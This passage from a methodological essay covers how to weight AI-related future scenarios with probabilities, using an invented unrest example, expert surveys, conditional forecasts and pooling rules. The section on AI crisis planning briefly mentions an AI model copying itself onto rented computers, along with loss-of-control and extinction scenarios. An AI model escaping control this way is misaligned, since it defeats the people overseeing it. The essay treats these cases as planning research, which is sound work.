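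The claim that readers will supply weights if the author doesn't has better evidence. Readers often give every scenario equal weight. In the running example, a reader who gave each of the four scenarios a weight of 0.25 would put the chance of serious unrest at about 16%, close to the 15.1% that the stated weights imply. But suppose the author had split the scenario of fast progress with weak support into two, one about laid-off clerks and one about unemployed graduates, each with a 40% chance of unrest. The same reader would then give each of the five scenarios a weight of 0.2 and arrive at 21%, although nothing about the country had changed.

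Some authors reply that readers should make these judgements for themselves, especially in a democracy. This argument is reasonable when a few well-informed officials work closely with the authors and can challenge their assumptions. It is less convincing when thousands of strangers will download the report, because the authors usually know more about the subject than most of those readers.

A set of scenarios without probabilities also can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. If a team says only that four futures are possible and one of them happens, the team learns nothing about its judgement. Official US energy projections, by contrast, named the year when China's energy use would pass America's. Successive editions moved the date closer, and China still passed the US sooner than projected. Because the projections gave dates, anyone could see how far off they were and in which direction.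 A set without probabilities can still fail if something happens that none of its scenarios covers, although when the scenarios are vague, the team can usually claim that one of them fits.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It produced them with six computer models and a range of storylines about population, growth and technology. In one scenario the world emits 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another 30 billion. The IPCC followed Shell's practice of not assigning probabilities. It called the six main scenarios "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

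The IPCC then reported that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100, without saying how probable any part of that range was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people can't decide how to respond to climate change until somebody assesses how likely it is (Schneider 2001, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*). Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely (Grubler and Nakicenovic 2001, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*).

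IPCC (2007), the panel's next major assessment, recorded a further argument from each side. Supporters of probabilities said that decision-makers would otherwise invent their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. Opponents said that researchers disagreed even about which models and inputs to use, so an expert's probabilities might misrepresent how little anyone knew. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) had also said in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that officials tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their existing values and priorities.

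Schneider's side was right about how people would use the scenarios. Many researchers who needed probabilities made their own, either by counting scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Most later studies used only two or three of the 40 scenarios, and most used only the emissions figures, not the storylines.

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith went further and argued that storylines without probabilities make people overconfident. Past projections of energy use had repeatedly given ranges that were too narrow. They thought detailed stories would make this worse, because a vivid account of one route to an outcome makes other routes harder to imagine. Their criticism also applies to stories with probabilities, unless the forecaster deliberately tries to think of the missing routes.

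Keith was also a co-author of *Global-Change Scenarios*, which takes a milder position. Parson and colleagues find the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, and weakest when it is a complex narrative. They also think that explicit likelihoods are more valuable when the readership is larger and more varied. By that standard, the IPCC should have said more about the likelihood of its emissions figures, even if it gave no probabilities for the storylines. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) similarly estimated probabilities for emissions within each storyline in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*.

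This division seems sensible for AI too. An author who projects unemployment in 2030 should say how likely the different levels are. An author who narrates a struggle between a company and its AI system could give a probability for the main outcome but not for the plot.

### What RAND and Brookings advise

In their RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues mostly side with those who oppose giving scenarios probabilities. They advise planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and more time preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. They compare such scenarios to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September, which governments plan for even if they think it unlikely. They also note that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

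The comparison supports having a plan, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. "Plausible" is also a judgement of likelihood, with an unstated cut-off. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, so an agency deciding whether to spend its budget now or over a decade needs at least a rough probability that they are right. The older work on robust decision making is a better source for the reasoning behind this advice than a review that language models largely drafted.

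Montgomery and Nelson warn of the opposite danger, that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from fixating on one scenario. Planners who find probabilities unreliable sometimes switch to "possibilistic" thinking, which considers how bad an event would be and sets aside how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson support this for events that officials would otherwise ignore, but they also describe how it can go wrong. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Preparing for one led to weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more probable. Their extreme case is the "one percent doctrine" that shaped US policy on Iraq, under which officials had to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty.

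Their own remedy implicitly weights scenarios by probability. They advise scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible, and so to avoid scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods nobody has invented yet. Anyone who follows this rule treats breakthroughs as improbable without having to defend a probability estimate.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, postpones the question of probability until the planner knows which probabilities matter. Lempert and colleagues recommend it for *deep uncertainty*, where people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values by which to judge the results. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

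1. List the plans under consideration.
2. Use a computer to create many possible futures by varying the uncertain assumptions.
3. Test every plan in every future.
4. Find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
5. Look for cheap changes that would protect the plan in those futures.
6. Work out how probable the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

Robust decision making uses thousands of simulations to find a plan's weaknesses, where an ordinary forecast might use them to estimate the probability of each outcome. In a climate study by Lempert and Michael Schlesinger, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of highly variable weather, so experts could disagree about the other uncertainties without changing the decision.

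Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts still need judgement to choose the models, ranges and plans. They also concede that ordinary forecasting is probably more useful when scientists understand a problem well or a planner has few ways to hedge.

Morgan suggests a shorter version that needs no simulation. In it, a planner first asks whether a different prediction would change the decision. If it wouldn't, the planner doesn't need a prediction. If it would, but nobody can predict precisely enough, the planner should look for a robust option or one that can proceed in stages.

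### How probable must fast progress be?

Suppose the government in the running example must decide how much support to give displaced workers before it knows how fast AI will progress. Serious unrest would cost the country 100 billion in its own currency. Strong support would cost 20 billion more than weak support if progress is fast, and 8 billion more if it is slow, because fewer people would lose their jobs. These costs, like the probabilities, are invented.

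The government could also pass a standby law that starts payments only if layoffs reach a set level. Keeping the scheme ready costs 1 billion. Under fast progress the payments start late, so the chance of unrest falls from 40% to 13% rather than to 10%. Under slow progress the payments never start.

| Plan, compared with weak support | Net gain if progress is fast (billions) | Net gain if progress is slow (billions) |
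| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong support | 0.30 × 100 − 20 = 10 | 0.05 × 100 − 8 = −3 |
| Standby law | 0.27 × 100 − 21 = 6 | −1 |

If $p$ is the probability of fast progress, strong support is worth its cost on average when

$$10p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{3}{13} \approx 0.23$$

The running example's 0.4 is well above this. But the standby law is the best choice when $p$ is between 1/7 (about 14%) and 1/3 (about 33%). The government should therefore keep support weak below that range, pass the standby law within it, and choose strong support above it. Two advisers who put the probability of fast progress at 40% and 80% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because they would recommend the same plan.

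The threshold depends on the cost of unrest as well. Leaving the standby law aside, these are the results for strong support:

| Cost of serious unrest (billions) | Strong support beats weak support if the probability of fast progress is above |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | No probability is high enough |
| 80 | 50% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 130 | 7% |
| 160 | 0% |

The calculation assumes that the payments prevent unrest. If the payments cause only two-thirds of the difference in unrest between strong and weak support, and unrest costs 100 billion, strong support breaks even under fast progress and loses money under slow progress. No probability of fast progress would then justify it on these grounds. The government would probably learn more from studying whether such payments reduce unrest than from refining the 0.4. The calculation also ignores the benefit to the workers who receive the payments, which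 might justify them even if they don't reduce unrest.

### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied some of these principles to AI emergencies. They asked what a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as an AI model copying itself onto rented computers, without first estimating how likely the crisis is. Their four classes of threat are loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. Each class has three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations to cover. When several scenarios fit a combination, the researchers prefer the more severe ones.

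The team then rated government capabilities against each scenario. The ratings cover whether a capability applies, whether officials could deploy it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government can rank the capabilities by different rules, such as "useful in most scenarios and rarely harmful" or "essential in the worst cases".

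Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The main exception was a rule that counts only decisive measures, under which restricting the deployment of AI systems came first. If the pattern holds, a government could start on the first two capabilities before settling its attitude to risk. However, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and say they don't hold the results strongly.

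The method also weights scenarios implicitly. It ranks each capability by the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule, so every scenario counts equally. Adding five similar cyberattack scenarios would therefore move cyber defences up the ranking. The paper describes this problem in an American exercise in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism. Covering every combination of the chosen dimensions limits the bias, but the choice of dimensions still affects the ranking. The ratings also leave out what each capability would cost to build, so they can't show how probable a crisis must be to justify the expense of preparing for it.

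### Ranges instead of single numbers

*Imprecise probabilities* are a middle position. A forecaster gives a lower and an upper limit and treats every probability between them as acceptable. The limits might come from two groups of experts who still disagree after seeing each other's evidence. If fast progress has a probability of 25% to 55%, slow progress must have a probability of 45% to 75%. With the running example's other figures unchanged, the probability of serious unrest is between about 13% and 18%.

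A range of probabilities is enough to choose between two plans if one is better throughout the range. Lempert and colleagues give a climate example, in which one policy beats another under any probability distribution that makes high sensitivity to carbon dioxide more likely than low sensitivity. In the running example, both strong support and the standby law beat weak support everywhere between 25% and 55%, so the government can rule out weak support without agreeing on a single probability.

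The same range can't settle the choice between strong support and the standby law, because the 33% threshold falls inside it. The government needs another rule, and neither of the two considered here is obviously correct. A cautious rule is to compare the plans at the probability in the range that is worst for each. This is 25% for both plans, and the government would choose the standby law, which gains 0.75 billion on average at that probability, compared with 0.25 billion for strong support. If the government used the midpoint of 40% instead, it would choose strong support, which gains 2.2 billion on average, compared with 1.8 billion for the standby law.

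Critics can also ask why the range starts at 25% and not 20%, the same complaint people make about single numbers. Wider limits are easier to defend but less useful. A forecaster who gave fast progress a probability of 5% to 90% would almost certainly avoid being overconfident, but would give the government no reason to rule out any of its three plans.

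## Eliciting scenario probabilities from experts

An expert asked for the chance of serious unrest by 2035 may give a number without knowing what assumptions are behind it. Researchers therefore often ask first for the probability of each scenario, and then for the probability of the outcome if that scenario occurs. They combine the answers themselves using simple arithmetic, but the probabilities people give also depend on how the questions divide possible futures into scenarios.

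### Two steps and a sum

If the scenarios $S_1$ to $S_n$ are exclusive and exhaustive, the probability of an outcome $U$ is

$$P(U) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(S_i) \times P(U \mid S_i)$$

where $P(S_i)$ is the weight of scenario $i$ and $P(U \mid S_i)$ is the conditional forecast for it. For the running example, the sum looks like this:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance of unrest | Contribution | Share of total |
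| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, weak support | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 53% |
| Fast progress, strong support | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 13% |
| Slow progress, weak support | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 28% |
| Slow progress, strong support | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 6% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.151 | 100% |

The scenario with fast progress and weak support contributes the most to the total chance of unrest, but the total is more sensitive to the conditional forecast for slow progress and weak support because that scenario has the largest weight. Raising the chance of unrest in that scenario by 10 percentage points adds 4.2 points to the total, while the same change under fast progress and weak support adds 2.

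Splitting the question lets different people answer different parts. AI researchers can judge the speed of progress, and political scientists can judge how people would react to it. This works only if both groups have the same scenario in mind, so the definitions need to be detailed.

It also helps to ask for the overall probability directly. If an expert says 25% but her other answers imply 15.1%, she has contradicted herself, and either figure could be more accurate. When giving the overall figure, she may have remembered a cause of unrest, such as a disputed election, that she forgot while thinking about layoffs.

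### Economists on slow, moderate and rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this approach in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only 3% of invited experts finished it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of all the economists they had invited.

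They described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable at it as a human professional and costs no more, whether or not anyone uses AI for it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Largely automated labs quickly improve existing technologies | AI does years of research in months or less |
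| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person a day | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints | AI can replace nearly the whole team | No human can outperform AI |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
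| Economists' average weight | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Each weight is the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would pick that scenario most often as the best match. The scenarios cover every outcome without a residual category because the panel has to pick one of them. The drawback is that a mixed outcome, such as a world with superhuman programmers and clumsy robots, must also go under one of the three labels.

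The researchers also showed respondents the results of an earlier survey, in which experts expected about 48% of such a panel to choose moderate progress. The economists' figure was very close, at 47.4%. They may simply have agreed with the experts, but because they saw the earlier results, the two surveys aren't independent evidence.

The other groups gave similar weights. Superforecasters put 12.6% on rapid progress and the public 18.1%.

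These are the median economist's forecasts for the US economy, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets:

| Outcome | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0%) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0%) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% (57.3–65.0%) | 59.3% (54.7–62.3%) |
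| Labour force participation, start of 2050 | 58.3% (50.0–65.0%) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0%) |

The last range comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study.

For growth to 2030, the scenario forecasts are consistent with the overall forecast. The median forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting them by the probability of each scenario gives about 2.5% (0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3). This is only a rough check, because the calculation strictly applies to averages, not medians.

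Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6% in early 2025, and an ageing population would lower it even without AI. Karger and colleagues estimate the effect of AI by comparing two scenarios. Participation in 2050 would be 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million people. They warn that the difference isn't a clean causal estimate, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too.

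Unemployment changes little in the same forecasts. The median economist expects 5% in 2050 overall and 6% if progress is rapid. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so millions of people could lose their livelihoods without unemployment passing 10%. Labor force participation may therefore be a better measure for a study of unrest.

If progress is rapid, economists also expect the richest 10% of households to own 80% of wealth in 2050, up from about 71% in 2023. The US share was last that high in 1939. They expect average life satisfaction to fall only from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale.

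These changes are large, but all have historical precedents, which is surprising for a world where machines outperform people at most mental and physical work. The economists' main reason for not expecting larger changes is that new technologies spread slowly, though they also cite shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and ageing. Under rapid progress, AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question.

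The survey included separate questions about policies. One policy, which resembles strong support in the running example, would give workers displaced by automation 75% of their former pay for up to 18 months. Respondents were told to ignore the political conditions under which a government might adopt each policy, so they were estimating its causal effect rather than making an ordinary conditional forecast. The survey did not include a question about whether this policy would prevent riots. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or participation by 2030, though 62% favoured it.

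### Where the economists disagree

Two economists can give different forecasts because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that most disagreement about AI and growth concerns the AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. For an outcome $Y$ and a scenario $S$,

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)]}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])}_{\text{between scenarios}}$$

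They then divided each part into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them:

| Source of variance | GDP growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
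| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

By this measure, about 98% of the disagreement over growth concerns how AI will affect the economy, and 2% concerns how fast AI will advance.

That split probably overstates the case against Cunningham. The calculation uses only two scenarios, rapid progress and everything else, because respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. Economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half giving it between 17% and 60%. Because the calculation combines slow and moderate progress, it counts disagreement about which is more likely as disagreement about the economy. This can't matter much for growth to 2030, since the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by 0.6 points. A bigger problem may be that "rapid" has no upper limit. An economist who imagines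 AI just past the threshold and one who imagines something far more powerful would seem to disagree only about economics.

A second survey supports the paper's conclusion. The institute's regular expert panel answered a shorter version in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main study. The later date or the different sample could explain the gap. The median forecast for growth to 2030 still stayed at 2.5%, as one would expect, because moving 10 percentage points of probability to a scenario with about one point more growth adds only 0.1 points. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.0% growth under rapid progress, while its economists expected 3.0%, so the choice of experts matters a lot for the second step.

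This is a reason for scenario builders to spend less effort on dividing AI progress into finer grades and more on factors such as support for displaced workers.

### Conditional forecasts without scenario weights

A group can also ask only about links between events, without assigning weights. The forecasting platform Metaculus did this in AI Pathways, a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The workshop took place soon after the institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

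The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society limits AI to roughly the level of GPT-5, which was then hypothetical. In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls the only superintelligent system. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand decisions to AI until the human population starts to fall. "Crash on Takeoff" ends in extinction. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the 20 or so most important into forecasting questions.

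About 20 people took part, with five or six answering each question. Some of their median forecasts were:

| Outcome | Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% |
| | No such catastrophe | 10% |
| AI agents that repeatedly improve their own software | No rules on how AI models can call themselves | 90% |
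| | Such rules exist | 67% |

Participants gave such rules only a 7% chance by 2027. Combining the last two rows gives 0.07 × 0.67 + 0.93 × 0.90, or about 88%, so the possibility of regulation hardly affected the overall forecast. Metaculus concluded that making the rules more likely could have a high impact, but that follows only if the rules themselves would cause the 23-point difference, which conditional forecasts can't establish.

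Conditional forecasts can limit a scenario's weight even when forecasters aren't asked to estimate that weight. Participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2030. "Crash on Takeoff" requires that and more, so its weight can't exceed 2%, even though it is one of only four scenarios. All these figures are rough because there were so few forecasters. The 80% chance they gave to a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 also sounds more alarming than it is, because a disaster qualified if it led a senior official of a major power to express concern in public.

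### Choosing questions that would change the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees*, published in 2024, are a more systematic way to choose such questions. Experts start from a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI, and suggest events in the next few years that would change the probability they assign to it. They then assume that one of these events has happened and ask what they would want to know next. Each answer adds a branch to the tree.

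A good question has to be capable of going either way, and its answer has to matter. One simple measure is how far the answer would move the forecast on average. For a yes-or-no condition $C$, this is

$$2 \times P(C) \times |P(U \mid C) - P(U)|$$

In the running example, the probability of unrest is 25% if progress is fast and 15.1% overall. Learning whether progress is fast would move the forecast by 2 × 0.4 × 0.099, or about 7.9 percentage points on average, and learning whether support is weak would move it by 5.7 points. Suppose a military coup has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the probability of unrest to 60%. Learning whether a coup will happen would move the forecast by only 0.9 points on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no.

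When the institute tried the method on AI risk, the resulting questions scored as more informative than popular questions from forecasting platforms. The scores depend on how much people expect an answer to change their minds, which may differ from how much it actually changes them.

Even good questions may do little to resolve disagreement in the short run. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project by the same institute that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. In the median pair, their probabilities of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. They expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions in 2030 would narrow this gap by about 1.2 points. The participants had each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding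 is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

### Twenty-four risks that overlap

A list of probabilities can look like a weighted scenario set without being one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT FutureTech and elsewhere, reports a three-round *Delphi study* of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and answer again.

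The experts considered 24 risks, including disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, from 2025 to 2030. According to the Australian news site IDM, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

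If the world carries on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical measures to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

All 24 risks stayed above 5%. Competition between AI developers and false information were among the five most severe risks, but the experts thought mitigation could bring both below 10%. Unemployment stayed above 10%, although it was not among the five most severe.

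The probabilities of the 24 risks if the world carries on as usual add up to more than 210%, which is possible because the risks can occur together. For example, if an AI system with dangerous capabilities carried out a cyberattack that also spread false information, that one disaster would count under three headings. The list also has no entry for a future without a catastrophe.

For the same reason, nobody can work out the chance of at least one catastrophe from these figures. If the risks were independent and each had only its minimum probability, the answer would be

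$$1 - 0.90^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 0.89$$

If a single event would set off all the risks, their overall probability could be little more than 10%, so a planner would need to know how the risks are linked.

The threshold is another reason for caution, because it counts a $100 billion loss, about 0.3% of annual US output, as catastrophic alongside a million deaths, which would be far more serious. The 89% above is also well over the 62% that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave to a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050, even though the 89% covers a period 20 years shorter. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 24 risks overlap heavily, that asking about them one by one inflated the answers, or both.

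### Why listing more possibilities raises their probability

People tend to judge an event as more probable when someone divides it into parts. Psychologists call this *unpacking*, and it is a close relative of the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with *support theory*, which says that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of $A$ as opposed to $B$ is

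$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If $A$ is the same event as "$A_1$ or $A_2$", the two descriptions must have the same probability. But in support theory, the longer description can have more support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

Suppose "serious unrest" has a support of 15 and "no serious unrest" 85, so an expert puts the chance of unrest at 15%. Someone then asks about "serious unrest over layoffs or over anything else". If layoffs and everything else each have a support of 10, the answer rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 85), or 19%, even though the expert has no new information.

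In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the US had a particular cause. They put natural causes at 58% on average, but when the category was unpacked into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. Unpacking unnatural causes in the same way raised the estimate from 32% to 53%, which was further from the true figure of below 8%.

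The same effect makes people underestimate the probability of a residual scenario. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. If a scenario set omits plausible futures, forecasters therefore can't rely on experts to assign enough probability to "none of the above" to cover them.

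Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-wrote the Karger study, found a similar problem with scenario exercises. In the early 1990s he asked specialists to work through possible futures for Canada, including the separation of Quebec, and for Japan. He reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that after the experts had imagined the possibilities in detail, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1. They found each story persuasive on its own and didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

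The effect was stronger among "foxes", Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. This was unexpected, because foxes were generally the better forecasters. Hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory, while foxes could see how almost any story might happen. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found the same pattern when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis. Those who considered separate ways it could have turned violent judged violence more probable.

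Scenario planners often want people to take neglected futures more seriously, and these experiments suggest that their exercises do that. But Quebec didn't separate, so anyone who assigned separation a higher probability because of the exercise became less accurate.

### Keeping the total at 1

When an expert's scenario weights sum to more than 1, it is usually better to show the expert the excess and ask which weights should fall than to rescale them all. Suppose an expert has read four vivid stories and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.4. Dividing each weight by 1.4 makes them sum to 1 but leaves no probability for futures outside the four stories. And if only the first story was detailed enough to mislead the expert, rescaling lowers the other three weights even though they weren't inflated.

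Experts whose probabilities add up to 100% from the start can still lean towards equal weights, as readers do when scenarios come without probabilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people start by dividing probability roughly evenly among the options they are given, with about one-third each for three options or one-sixth each for six, and then adjust too little. Leading specialists in decision analysis did this too, although people who knew more about the subject did it less. In the Karger survey, this bias could mean that the 14% for rapid progress is too high, and that economists would have given it less if the researchers had split slow progress into two scenarios.

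Building the set from yes-or-no questions avoids part of the problem. In experiments on support theory, the probabilities people give to an event and to its opposite usually add up to about 1. The running example therefore uses two such questions, first whether progress is fast and then whether support is strong. People are still drawn towards equal weights, which now means 50% for each answer.

Support theory also suggests describing both sides in equal detail. Suppose the expert who moved from 15% to 19% now considers how the country could stay calm, for example because unions negotiate shorter hours or displaced workers find jobs in care. If this raises the support for calm from 85 to 100, the expert's estimate of the chance of unrest falls back to 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. Most published sets of AI scenarios describe disasters more vividly than uneventful futures, so they could easily raise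 readers' estimates of the chance of disaster.

Researchers can also ask respondents to revise inconsistent answers. Karger and colleagues flagged respondents whose overall forecast fell outside the range of their three conditional forecasts, which is impossible if the scenarios are exhaustive. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters could revise their answers, and the researchers excluded any that were still inconsistent. In the main results for growth, this left 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise.

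The checks hardly changed the results. The economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. This is reassuring about the medians, but it doesn't show that the checks improved accuracy. A respondent can also pass every check and still be biased towards giving the scenarios equal weights.

To detect that drift, researchers have to vary the list. They could randomly give half the experts the running example's four scenarios and the other half a version that splits fast progress with weak support into two. If the first group gives that scenario 20% and the second gives its two parts 30% in total, the extra 10 points come from the split. Fox and Clemen recommend using more than one division of the possibilities for this reason. A survey of 400 people loses little precision by doing this, but with only 69 economists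 the two groups could easily differ by several points through chance alone.

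## Combining, testing and updating the probabilities

Suppose the government in the running example asks three political scientists for the chance of serious unrest by 2035, and they answer 2%, 15% and 60%. It wants a single figure for its budget. Combining several people's or models' probabilities into one is called *pooling*, and common pooling rules give results from 7% to 26% here. Which rule makes sense depends mostly on how much information the three experts share.

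### Four pooling rules

| Rule | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by the number of forecasters | 25.7% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the root, and convert back to a probability | 14.9% |
| Extremizing | Raise the pooled odds to a power above 1 (here 1.5), which pushes the probability away from 50% | 6.8% |

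The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% means odds of 1.5. For forecasts $p_1$ to $p_n$, the geometric mean of odds $o$ and the pooled probability $p$ are

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

The three odds are 0.0204, 0.176 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0054, its cube root is 0.175, and 0.175 ÷ 1.175 gives 14.9%.

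The arithmetic mean suits a government that thinks one of the three understands the country correctly but can't tell which. Each has a one-third chance of being right, so the government can average their forecasts in the same way that it would weight conditional forecasts by the probability of each scenario. But high forecasts dominate the mean. If the sceptic changed her answer from 2% to 0.02%, the mean would fall only to 25.0%, even though she would now consider unrest a hundred times less likely.

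The geometric mean of odds would fall to 3.6%. That is reasonable if she has good evidence for such a small number, but not if she answered in a hurry. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled probability zero. The rule works best when people have seen the same evidence and each has weighed it with some error. If all three forecasters learn something that triples their odds, the pooled odds also triple, so the government gets the same result whether it pools before or after the news. The median is the safest choice when some respondents may have misread the question, as in most large surveys.

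These three rules always give an answer between the lowest and highest forecast, which can be wrong when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the figure to 20%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 2.25. Someone who knew all three would multiply the odds by 2.25 three times and get 56%. But if the forecasters all read the same report, the right answer is still 20%.

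Extremizing tries to correct for this. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested an extremized geometric mean of odds on forecasts by over 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common rules. They could work out how strongly to extremize because the outcomes of those events were known, but there are no such outcomes yet for forecasts of AI upheaval. The standard formula can also move forecasts of rare events in the wrong direction. It would push the 20% in the last example down to 11%, because it moves forecasts away from 50%, whereas the new evidence had moved them up from 10%. For serious unrest, the mean or median without extremizing is easier to defend, as long as the individual forecasts appear beside it.

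### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Pooling assumes that the remaining differences are partly error, so it would help to know whether discussion removes them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest that rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

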